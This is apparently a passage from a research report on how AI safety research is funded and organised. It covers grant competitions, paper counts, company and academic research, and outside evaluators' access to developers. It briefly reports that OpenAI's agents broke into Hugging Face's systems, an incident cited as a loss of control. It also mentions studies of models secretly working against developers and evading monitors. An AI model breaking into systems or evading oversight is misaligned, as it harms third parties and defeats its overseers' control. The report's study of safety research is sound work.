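The project also searched each safety paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was a sign of real support or only a passing mention.

Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, is credited in 120 papers, or about 5% of the field's conference papers. The next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, is credited in 10, and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Some of the 120 papers were funded by grants won in open competitions and others by grants that Open Philanthropy's staff arranged themselves, so the competitions' share is smaller, and nobody has counted it separately.

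In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to an organisation or funder on the list. In 2026 there were 999 safety papers, and 150 of the 954 whose full text the project could retrieve had such a tie, or 16%. Nine papers are too few to say much about 2019, but the share in 2026 was also lower than in the earlier years combined. About 600 papers had a tie across all years, which means that roughly a third did before 2026. The search probably missed about 10% of ties to organisations, which is too few to change the result. The yearly number of safety papers rose by 990 between 2019 and 2026, and at least about 800 of the additional papers had no known tie to anyone on the list.

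Safety research may have grown because powerful language models made it interesting, with grants hardly mattering. Or early grants may have paid for the first people and methods and made the subject respectable, after which others joined without needing the same funders' money. Both explanations predict a rising number of papers that credit no safety funder, so acknowledgements can't show which is right.

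### What the timing suggests

The open competitions of 2023 to 2025 came too late to have caused the jump. Authors submitted the papers accepted in 2024 between autumn 2023 and spring 2024. The NSF made its first safety awards in December 2023, and OpenAI's competition opened at about the same time. Open Philanthropy's $40 million call and the UK's Alignment Project came in 2025. Only the Future of Life Institute's open rounds, in 2015 and 2018, came much earlier, and together they awarded less than $10 million.

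Non-competitive grants did come early enough that they could have affected the paper counts. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. By 2024 it had fallen 40% to 70%, depending on the method of counting, while the number of safety papers rose twelvefold. A student hired in 2021 might publish in 2024, so these figures are compatible with either a delayed effect or no effect.

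The FTX Future Fund, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave $18.7 million to AI safety in 2022 and stopped when the exchange failed that November. Safety papers on the preprint server arXiv still rose from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023 and 2,191 in 2024. However, OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the collapse, so these counts cannot isolate the effect of losing the funder.

ChatGPT was one of several changes that could explain the growth without any help from grants:

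- Its release gave researchers a new kind of system to study and made the subject famous. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which tracks research articles more widely, also found an especially big jump in 2023.
- Developers such as Meta released open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. Interpretability needs access to a model's internals, and academics no longer had to ask a company for it.
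- Companies found uses for some of the work. Papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and on related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, because the technique had become a standard way to make a chatbot useful. Investors also put about $268 million into safety start-ups.
- Governments set up safety institutes around the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and their money overtook philanthropy's at about that time. Some of it is announced budgets, so the amount spent may be smaller.

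The subjects that grew also don't match those that funders paid for. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found only about $1 million of grants specifically for interpretability, which has 37 times as many papers as the field's average ratio of papers to money would predict. Testing of AI systems received about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. But this comparison leaves out company payrolls and general support for organisations, which pay for a lot of interpretability work, and the database's caveats describe its causal explanations as interpretation.

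RLHF is also the best example of early support leading to later results. Paul Christiano, one of the 2015 winners, co-wrote a 2017 paper on training AI systems from human preferences, which RLHF directly builds on. Almost none of the thousands of later papers would have reason to acknowledge a 2015 grant. But researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did the 2017 work, and companies had a strong commercial reason to develop it further.

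On this evidence, the arrival of ChatGPT and open-weight models explains the timing of the growth, and probably most of its size. Early grants may have mattered more for giving newcomers some methods, a vocabulary and a few people who could supervise a thesis. That has some value, but a count of papers can't measure it.

### What acknowledgements leave out

A paper that credits no safety funder may still have had a grant. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 51% credited a public or nonprofit funder and 10% credited a company. In machine learning, 36% credited a public or nonprofit funder and 53% credited no funder. They treat the shares crediting a funder as lower bounds, because authors forget to acknowledge funders and databases miss some acknowledgements.

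General research agencies don't belong on a list of safety funders, so a paper with an ordinary government grant usually counts as having no tracked tie. If safety papers in 2026 resemble the machine learning papers that Gnewuch and Ruas studied, about 290 of the 804 papers with no tracked tie had public or nonprofit money. Much of that money may come from outside the West. Stanford HAI's count of responsible AI papers for 2025 includes 812 from Chinese institutions and 394 from American ones. In 2024 the United States led by 788 to 322. The lead reversed so quickly that the data may have changed as well as the research.

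Acknowledgements can also miss sponsors when funding is joint. Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of the planned budget of the NSF's safety programme, but a winner would naturally thank the NSF. The UK AI Security Institute lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences among the Alignment Project's backers, and few authors will thank all of them.

Indirect effects are even harder to trace through funding acknowledgments. A rejected applicant who pursues the idea anyway won't acknowledge the funder, and neither will a student who trained on a grant and now publishes from a company. Acknowledgments also overstate the influence of some grants, because authors often list every grant they hold, including those that had little to do with the paper.

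Who counts as "outside" the field also depends on how safety is defined. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argued that early estimates of spending on the field were too low because they left out research beyond the effective altruism community, in areas such as verification and transparency. Some of those researchers may have done much the same work throughout, but a narrow classifier would count their papers as safety research only once they began to write about language models.

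### A better test

To see what a call changes, an analyst could compare the topics it names with similar topics it leaves out, before and after. The topics left out show what would have happened anyway, so the effect is:

papers after the call − (papers before the call × growth of the topics left out)

This comparison works only if both sets of topics would have grown at about the same rate without the call. Funders tend to name topics that are already rising, so the analyst should check that the two sets were growing together in the years before the call. The best comparison topics are those the funder's staff considered and dropped at the last moment.

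Here is an invented example, with five topics in each set.

| | Papers in the two years before | Papers in the two years after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics named in the call | 100 | 350 | 3.5 times |
| Similar topics left out | 80 | 200 | 2.5 times |

If the funder's topics had grown only as fast as the others, they would have reached 250 papers rather than 350, so the estimated effect is 100 papers, not the full increase of 250. Comparing the increases directly, 250 papers on the funder's topics and 120 on the others, gives an effect of 130. Neither method is wrong, so the analyst should choose one before looking at the data.

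The call may also have drawn people away from the other topics. Suppose that 20 of the 350 papers came from teams that would otherwise have worked on the topics left out. Without the call, those topics would have grown 2.75 times, to 220 papers, and the same growth would have brought the named topics to 275. The call's estimated effect on the named topics then falls to 75 papers, and the total across all ten topics rises by only 55.

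Comparing winners with near-winners, as studies of NIH grants have done, estimates how much winning changes the topics of a team's papers. Suppose each group has 30 teams, and each team publishes six papers in the two years after the decision. Before the call, 10% of each group's papers are on the topics it names. Afterwards, the share is 50% for the winners and 30% for the near-winners. Winning therefore moves 20% of the winners' 180 papers, or 36, onto those topics.

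Using both tests makes it possible to separate the winners' papers from everyone else's. The call added 75 to 100 papers on its topics, and the winners account for 36 of them, so about 40 to 65 came from people who won nothing. One would expect such followers if a call makes a subject respectable. If the two tests had given about the same number, there would be no sign of followers, and if both had come out near zero, the grants would hardly have mattered.

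Real data would be noisier. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of arXiv papers on interpretability grew nearly tenfold and the number on RLHF and related methods grew about seventyfold, and no call for proposals explains that difference. With five topics in each set, one such boom would hide the effect of a competition. The test needs dozens of topics, several calls, or both.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied a before-and-after comparison to AI safety grants. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) uses this method on citations between computer science fields to measure the influence of deep learning. It doesn't examine funding, but it suggests that publication records are good enough for the method.

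The closest study of funding is on energy. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, compared scientists who won grants from the US Department of Energy and the NSF with similar scientists who had not. After the award, the winners' publications moved closer to the grant's subject than the comparison group's did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that explicitly tries to attract newcomers, and smaller for the NSF's general calls. Matched scientists are a weaker comparison than near-winners, because they may never have wanted to change subject. Still, the effect's presence outside medicine is encouraging for safety funders, and the results suggest that calls aimed at newcomers shift the direction of research more than general calls do.

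AI safety funders could run a rough version soon. They could check whether the research areas Open Philanthropy starred in its 2025 call have since grown faster than the other areas it listed, and whether both groups have grown faster than the areas it left out. They could use the Alignment Project's rejected finalists for the other comparison. Conference papers from 2027 would be the earliest good evidence, since most of the money from both calls arrived too late to affect the 2026 counts.

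## What academic and corporate researchers each do better

Winners of open competitions mostly work at universities and nonprofits, while a few companies have the most capable AI systems. Funding these outsiders makes sense only if they can do something useful that company researchers can't or won't do. Company researchers have better models, far more computing power and a direct route into products. Academics can choose their questions and usually publish what they find. Good evidence supports these differences, but academics use their freedom less than one might expect, and a grant can't buy everything they lack.

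### What companies study and what they leave alone

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers looked through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They assigned each paper to the subject that fitted it best. Because companies don't publish everything, the report also considers what a company would gain from working on each subject.

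| Subject | Papers | What a company stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback in training | 31 | More helpful chatbots, fewer embarrassing answers |
| Interpretability | 19 | Better understanding of its models, which may help it build stronger ones |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Sales in fields that need high reliability |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and customers |
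| Power-seeking | 3 | Little, and limits on it could make agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable products |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little in the near term |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Compliance with privacy law, fewer damaging failures |
| Model organisms | 1 | Little, and it may attract regulation |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Some, as companies sell more agents |
| AI control | 0 | Freedom to use models it doesn't fully trust |

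The top four subjects account for 69 of the 80 papers, or 86%, and all four help a company sell products or satisfy regulators. RLHF, a safety technique that also makes chatbots more useful, is the clearest case. Company researchers have a large advantage on a subject like this because they can build a result into a product, watch how millions of people use it and correct what goes wrong.

Delaney and colleagues named three subjects with few papers that companies would probably go on neglecting:

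- Model organisms. A company that shows how its models could learn to deceive people may bring on new rules. It may also look negligent if a product later fails in that way.
- Multi-agent safety, which covers dangers that arise when AI systems interact, such as a model colluding with the model that is supposed to supervise it. When several companies' systems fail together, it's hard to know whom to blame.
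- Safety by design, the search for kinds of AI that are safer than today's, for example with a mathematical proof that the risk stays below a limit. This could take many years, and the first such systems would probably be less capable.

These predictions are more than two years old, and the one about multi-agent safety looks out of date. In June 2026 Google DeepMind helped fund a competition on the subject. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The argument about unclear blame doesn't apply when all the agents belong to one developer. Developers now run many copies of their own agents, so they have a strong reason to study how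 the copies behave together.

Model organisms have attracted outside money, including from Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. Safety by design still looks unattractive to companies, although the British agency ARIA has put £59 million into one version of it. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that outsiders should do foundational work that would matter if today's methods stop scaling. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't plan to do much of that work itself.

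The study also predicted that companies would take up AI control if outsiders showed it was promising. That seems to have happened. OpenAI now has systems for monitoring its own agents, and it has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its monitoring.

The counts are small, and a zero means few papers rather than none, because the title search missed some. One it missed was *Melting Pot*, DeepMind's set of tests for cooperation between AI systems.

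Academics have mostly chosen the same subjects as the companies, though they are free to fill the gaps the companies leave. Interpretability, alignment training, robustness and red-teaming dominate the conference papers on safety, and model organisms hardly appear. Researchers from the three leading developers wrote or co-wrote at most a tenth of those papers, so their involvement doesn't explain the pattern. Under the academic-freedom model, scientists choose what interests them, but their work also has to get past conference reviewers. A funder who relies on academics to find the neglected subjects by themselves will probably be disappointed, which is a good argument for grant calls that name those subjects.

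### Whose papers get attention

Strauss and colleagues compared companies with universities by crediting each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. Between January 2020 and March 2025, the universities produced 3,578 papers on generative AI of all kinds and the companies 1,527. The companies' papers had more citations both in total (119,845 against 78,858) and on average (78 against 22). Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the four most-cited universities together. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each far ahead of every university in the sample.

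Part of this advantage comes from having widely used products, because researchers who test a model usually cite the paper that introduced it. A few papers also account for a large share of the citations. The data left out an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised the company's total of 17,709 by almost three quarters. Still, company papers had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1% after the analysis accounted for subject.

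Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Academics did more on harms that arise once a product is in use. They wrote 53 papers on misinformation and 53 on medical uses, while the companies wrote eight on misinformation and nine on medical uses. Only academics still gave much attention to ethics and bias. However, these subjects made up only 6% of academic papers and 4% of company ones. Most of them also concern harms well short of catastrophe, so this research is weak evidence that academics fill the gaps that matter most for catastrophic risk.

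Gnewuch and Ruas grouped papers by funder instead. In their data for 2018 to 2022, the median paper had 86 citations if it had company funding, 44 if it had public or nonprofit funding, and 10 if it credited no funder. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020 and then fell to 9% in 2022, perhaps because companies had begun to publish more on their own websites. The data cover AI in general and end before most of the growth in safety research.

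Some of the study's other figures should be treated with caution. It reports that 12% of company-funded papers had high impact, against 4% of those with public or nonprofit funding. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers from the past five years have at least *h* citations each. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while one with public or nonprofit funding needed 893. The study also says that the type of funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but 0.133 is the correlation. The share of variation is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

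Company-funded papers cite one another about two percentage points more than the average paper cites them, which the study's title describes as insularity. But publicly funded papers favour their own group even more strongly, and so do papers with no funder.

### How much of a company's research is about safety

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) had a language model sort the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's website, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index into safety, capabilities and other. The share classed as safety had been falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at Google DeepMind, where much of the output concerned applications and new capabilities. The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, who suggested that product staff there might simply be announcing more of their work.

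Readers of a forum copy of Finke's post pointed out two larger problems. The count left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes many of its safety posts. And developers seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so safety probably makes up a much larger share of their publications than of their research.

Hours worked would be a better measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the workweeks its staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from researchers who changed subject, and the growth sped up after the Hugging Face incident. Safety could still be a small part of the total, but the rise shows how quickly a company can redirect people when it wants to. The NIH evidence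 suggests that a grant programme would need a great deal of money and several years to do the same.

### Who can publish

Companies decide which of their results outsiders see. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the companies and universities they tracked published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. They think DeepMind's drop may be due to competition and to its change from a pure research laboratory into the maker of Gemini.

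Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Delaney and colleagues note that a paper on defending models against attack can help the attackers, and that some safety methods would also help a rival build a better product. Other results stay private because nobody wants to write them up.

Professors can usually publish without permission, but this changes when their work depends on a company's private data or models. According to Strauss and colleagues, companies that partner with academics typically restrict what the academics can see and require approval before publication. Academics who want to study the most important systems may therefore have to give up some of the independence that makes outside research useful.

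### Computing power and speed

OpenAI's report also indicates how much better equipped company researchers are. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, mostly through agents that write and run code, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. In an earlier report, OpenAI (2026) put the median at a little over $600 a day in mid-August.

Safety grants are small by comparison. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outsiders up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models further, to do safety research on open-weight models. At $2,400 a day, $50,000 lasts about 21 days. The table applies the same calculation to awards in other competitions, using the exchange rate in OpenAI's announcement of its grant to the Alignment Project.

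| Award | Days at $600 (median, mid-August) | Days at $2,400 (median, October) | Days at $23,000 (90th percentile, October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, largest: $50,000 | 83 | 21 | 2 |
| Alignment Project, smallest: £50,000 | 112 | 28 | 3 |
| Schmidt Sciences interpretability call, smallest: $300,000 | 500 | 125 | 13 |
| Alignment Project, largest: £1 million | 2,232 | 558 | 58 |

The Alignment Project's entire £27 million would pay for the AI use of about 60 median OpenAI researchers for a 250-day working year, with nothing left for salaries.

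These comparisons exaggerate the gap in some ways. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, although an outsider without a discount does. Tinker credits buy training runs, not hours of an agent's work. Company researchers also spend some of this money on work that academics don't do, such as monitoring large training runs. A mathematician working on alignment theory may need very little computing.

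The gap is also growing faster than grant programmes can adjust. According to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*, the Alignment Project's second round was due about a year after its first. The median OpenAI researcher's use of AI quadrupled in roughly the two months after mid-August. An applicant who set a computing budget in August would have found it far too small by October. A funder could leave the computing budget open until the project starts and add to it later, which is easier for a foundation than for a government department.

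More computing doesn't bring a proportional increase in good research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that coding agents have cut the time to try out an experimental tool from several days to one. But the agents still struggle to plan experiments and judge results, and people often have to correct work that looks finished. Even so, when OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

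Academics are therefore weakest on projects that need many large experiments done quickly. Their disadvantage is much smaller when the hard part is having the right idea, so a competition with small awards should favour those projects. A funder who wants outsiders to run experiments at the scale of a company has to make much larger awards to fewer teams.

### Where researchers learn the work

Universities train people for years, and companies then hire many of them. Gnewuch and Ruas cite research finding that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. Strauss and colleagues write that experts regularly move in both directions, even though academics and company staff wrote surprisingly few papers together.

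Companies also train outsiders, but more briefly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a programme that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows get a stipend, computing support and advice from OpenAI staff, and OpenAI expects each of them to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset. Five months with a good mentor can teach someone how to run experiments on language models, but a doctorate leaves much more time for research that might fail.

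Some of the most productive training happens outside both universities and developers. Of the organisations in the conference count, MATS led the most safety papers, with 48. Google DeepMind led 42 but had authors on 107, so its staff often contribute to work that other people lead. This kind of mentoring costs a company little and gives a student contact with people who know the current systems, which may be worth more than a larger stipend.

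Competitions that fund students are partly paying to train companies' future staff, since companies can't produce experienced researchers quickly however much they spend. Company hiring therefore isn't really an alternative to university grants, because it depends on training that someone else has funded.

### Company money and independence

Company money could affect which questions academics ask and what they are willing to say. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argued that such funding can improve a company's image, influence which questions scientists choose and help the company find sympathetic experts. This can happen without anyone falsifying a result. For example, a researcher who hopes for another grant may avoid a subject that would annoy the sponsor.

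Gnewuch and Ruas cite a study which found that 59% of papers on the ethical and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with a financial tie to a large technology company. These ties don't prove bias, but when most papers in a field have them, its researchers will find it hard to persuade the public that their judgements of those companies are independent.

When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, it said the money would not influence the selection and would only let the fund support more of the projects that had already passed expert review. The fund pooled this money, about a fifth of the total, with that of its other sponsors, so no winner can tell which company paid for a particular project.

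This is a good safeguard against a company picking its friends, and other company sponsors should copy it. It does less to protect the choice of research topics from company influence. A fund that hopes for another large contribution next year has some reason to avoid calls for proposals that would, for example, disprove a developer's safety claims. Applicants may also want computing credits or jobs from the same companies. A funder can reduce these pressures by securing several years of money in advance and reserving some topics for government and foundation money.

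Thinking Machines' grants are closer to the company's own business, because it releases open-weight models and wants to know how to make them safer to release. But its call for proposals also invites unwelcome answers. The company asks how much harm such models could do in the worst case, and says that results showing a safeguard can't work would be useful.

Independence matters most for safety evaluations. Delaney and colleagues point out that a developer has a reason to design tests that its own models will pass. A testing firm that depends on developers for income has a similar reason to be lenient, as auditors sometimes are with the companies that pay them. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and philanthropists support work on evaluations however much the companies do. A grant removes the evaluator's need to please a customer, but it doesn't provide access inside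 the company.

### Whether outsiders lack money or access

What outside researchers need depends on the project. Economists applying the theory of incentives to AI need salaries and time. Someone studying the internals of an open-weight model needs computing power, which a grant can also pay for. But someone who wants to know whether a developer's newest model is trying to get round its monitors needs access to the model, its training data and records of what it did, which no grant competition can buy if the developer refuses.

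Developers have given outsiders limited access for years. OpenAI says it has let independent organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let outsiders work inside their companies.

Anthropic's arrangement is more generous. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Without it, outsiders would have had to rely on the company's own account.

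Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than it gives METR. It is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the top one. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the section of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 cover four organisations, each with a different task:

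- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, another research laboratory that evaluates AI models, will look for weaknesses in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.
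- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will examine models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish what it finds.

Zvi Mowshowitz describes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

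Critics argue that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams, too.

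The criticism is fair, but even this narrower access is valuable. Apollo's team will put in two person-years, which would cost $600,000 at an assumed $300,000 per person per year, including overheads. That is less than the largest Alignment Project grant. Apollo will also get the tools and computing it needs for its tests. If its six people used AI as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher for 85 working days, that use would cost about $1.2 million at list prices. Access can therefore provide computing as well as information that has no market price.

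Access is also of limited use without enough skilled people. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or missed key details. More money for staff would have helped, and so would more time at OpenAI.

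Research on the newest models depends first on access and second on money. For most other safety research, money is enough. Developers have granted access for reasons other than foundation funding. OpenAI said that its assessments also support its commitments under an agreement with the White House, and both companies were under heavy public pressure after the summer's incidents. A funder that wants developers to give outsiders access may therefore achieve more by supporting work on rules that require it than by adding money to a competition.

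Competitions could still help decide who gets in. Reuters reported experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. A developer that sponsors a competition could offer a few places inside the company and let the competition's reviewers fill them, subject to security checks. This would also open places to academics, since all of them so far have gone to specialist organisations. This arrangement wouldn't suit a round with 60 winners, and a developer may reasonably refuse to show its most sensitive systems to people it didn't choose. But Anthropic's lowest tier, which covers narrow questions, could be a practical place to start.

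### When a grant to a company researcher buys something

A funder could also give grants to researchers who already have access. The usual objection is that their employers can afford to pay for the work. At $2,400 a day, the AI used by a median OpenAI researcher would cost about $600,000 over a 250-day working year, not counting salary. A $300,000 grant would cover half of that, but it's unlikely to change what the researcher does, which depends mainly on what managers allow. The company could also accept the grant and spend the money it saved on something else.

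Suppose a large developer would have funded 80% of the proposals its staff submit. At $500,000 per grant, a funder would then spend $2.5 million for each project that wouldn't otherwise have happened. If universities would have found other money for half of their proposals, the cost would be $1 million. These percentages are invented, but a funder would need a strong reason to believe that the company's percentage was lower than the universities'.

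A grant could pay a developer's staff to turn an internal tool into something that other companies and academics can use, with documentation and support. The company has already paid for the research, so the grant would pay for the release. The company may agree if the tool reveals nothing about its products, and the funder can easily check whether the company has released the tool as promised.

Universities may also be better placed to lead work that needs several developers at once. Testing how one company's agents behave when they meet a rival's requires both companies to take part, and Delaney and colleagues mention that the companies may worry about antitrust law or revealing trade secrets. A neutral sponsor could pay a university to run the tests and cover the companies' costs. This may be a good reason for Google DeepMind's multi-agent competition to let companies take part but not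 lead.

Small companies, unlike large ones, may not have the money for safety research. US Department of Energy grants helped small firms, and a start-up with a dozen staff may drop a safety project that no customer will pay for. The funder should ask who would buy the result, because investors can probably pay for the work if there are plenty of likely customers.

A grant might be most useful to a company researcher who wants to leave temporarily. A year's salary at a university would let someone from a developer's safety team work on a subject the employer has no use for and teach students about current systems. To compete with company pay, the grant would have to be far larger than an ordinary academic salary. The researcher would also lose access to the company's models and remain bound by its confidentiality rules. But the grant would fund a year of work that the employer had no reason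 to pay for.

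## What funders chose when they compared competitions with other methods

Besides paying a company researcher, a funder can spend safety money without a competition by recruiting a founder for a project it wants, letting other people choose the grants, or paying for training, finished results or quick experiments. Several AI safety funders have tried more than one method and then changed the mix, which is some evidence about what worked. The evidence is weak because funders grade their own grants and mostly publicise the good ones, and some of the fullest accounts are recruitment posts written by people who want grantmaking to sound important. Still, funders see rejected proposals and private results that outsiders don't, and nobody seems to have run a trial comparing the methods.

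### Why Coefficient Giving closed a call

On 25 January 2026, Coefficient Giving closed its request for proposals on AI governance, which it had hoped to keep open indefinitely. It said it was pleased with the applications it had funded but wanted its staff to find and fill gaps themselves instead of running the call. It expects to open more governance calls but hasn't decided when.

The head of Coefficient's governance team had described some of the gaps in late 2025, in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. Neither Coefficient nor other funders receive promising applications for most of the work Coefficient would like to see, such as technology for checking that countries keep to an AI treaty, software that would let a developer build and run its models inside protected hardware, and policy work in neglected countries. Coefficient sometimes fills such a gap by active grantmaking.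 Its staff sketch a project, look for someone who could lead it, persuade that person to take the money, and reshape the project around the founder's strengths. This takes far more staff time than judging incoming applications.

A lack of good applications is evidence against open calls only if the right people felt invited, and Coefficient's rules put some of them off. Its governance call generally preferred researchers who worked with established institutions and discouraged proposals for new organisations with several aims. Someone thinking of starting a laboratory for treaty verification could have applied for a focused project, but might well have concluded that the money was for think tanks. The wording of the call may have caused some of the gaps.

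Coefficient's technical safety team still expects to run open calls, and trainee grantmakers who join it through MATS may help draft them. Among other teams, the call for training, events and similar projects stays open until further notice, and the biosecurity team opened a new call in spring 2026. The forecasting call closed in February. Later that month, Coefficient began winding down the fund behind it and told applicants, who had already written their proposals, to expect fewer awards than it had announced.

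Grantmakers also use calls to help persuade researchers to propose better work. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel (2025) describes spending most of the job drawing out better proposals by writing calls, pitching research ideas and steering applicants towards larger plans. In one case, Jason Gross asked for $10,000 for the computing in an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, $1 million. They founded Theorem, a start-up that works on proving mathematically that software does what it should, and say they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious otherwise.

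This is unusually direct testimony about what would otherwise have happened. But Mendel chose the case for a recruitment post, and Theorem's high valuation shows only that investors expect it to make money. The story also began with a small request, possibly from a stranger, that a funder who only seeks out founders might never have received.

Staff shortages probably explain the move away from small competitive awards better than any finding about results does. In late 2025, Coefficient's technical team had three grant investigators and was making more than $140 million of grants a year, or about $47 million each. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Coefficient published 226 AI safety grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. Checking a $50,000 proposal from an unknown researcher may take much of the time needed for a $1 million one. A funder with plenty of money and few staff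 will therefore tend to make large grants, even if small ones do more good per dollar.

### Whether part-time evaluators could do it

Mendel argues that each additional grantmaker directs tens of millions of dollars to projects that would otherwise get nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes on people from the field for a month or two, and they move millions of dollars to organisations that look good and short of money. In May 2026, one of its occasional evaluators challenged Coefficient's staff about this approach, reasoning that Coefficient could do the same if it works, and that the fund is doing harm and should stop if it doesn't.

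The head of Coefficient's governance team gave several reasons why a good organisation might be short of money. It might want funders other than Coefficient, or its next project might be useful but not quite good enough. It might have found a use for more money only recently, or be waiting for Coefficient to look at its request. He also said his team would spend most of its new staff time on strategy and recruiting founders, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly responds to applications.

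The reply is partly right, but hiring more grantmakers would help only with the waiting list and with organisations whose needs have changed. It wouldn't get money to projects that Coefficient has judged not good enough. If the waiting list is the problem, temporary evaluators could handle routine renewals while permanent staff look for founders.

Part-time evaluators can also have too little time for each application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks each recommender for about 30 hours of work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has done the job four times, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that more than 200 applications remained in the latest round after a first screening. That leaves less than nine minutes for each. He often worked much longer than the official hours and still thought the process was breaking down.

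He also received more good applications than he could support. He had struggled to find worthy ones in 2021, but in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* he describes an abundance in 2024 and even more in 2025. A fund can have too many good applicants in popular subjects and none in treaty verification, so this is consistent with Coefficient's complaint about gaps.

### The $160 million grant to Resolution

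Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160M to the nonprofit Resolution, shows how quickly a funder can act without a competition when it already knows whom it wants to fund. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution was only a month old when it announced the grant. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, which runs the Alignment Project.

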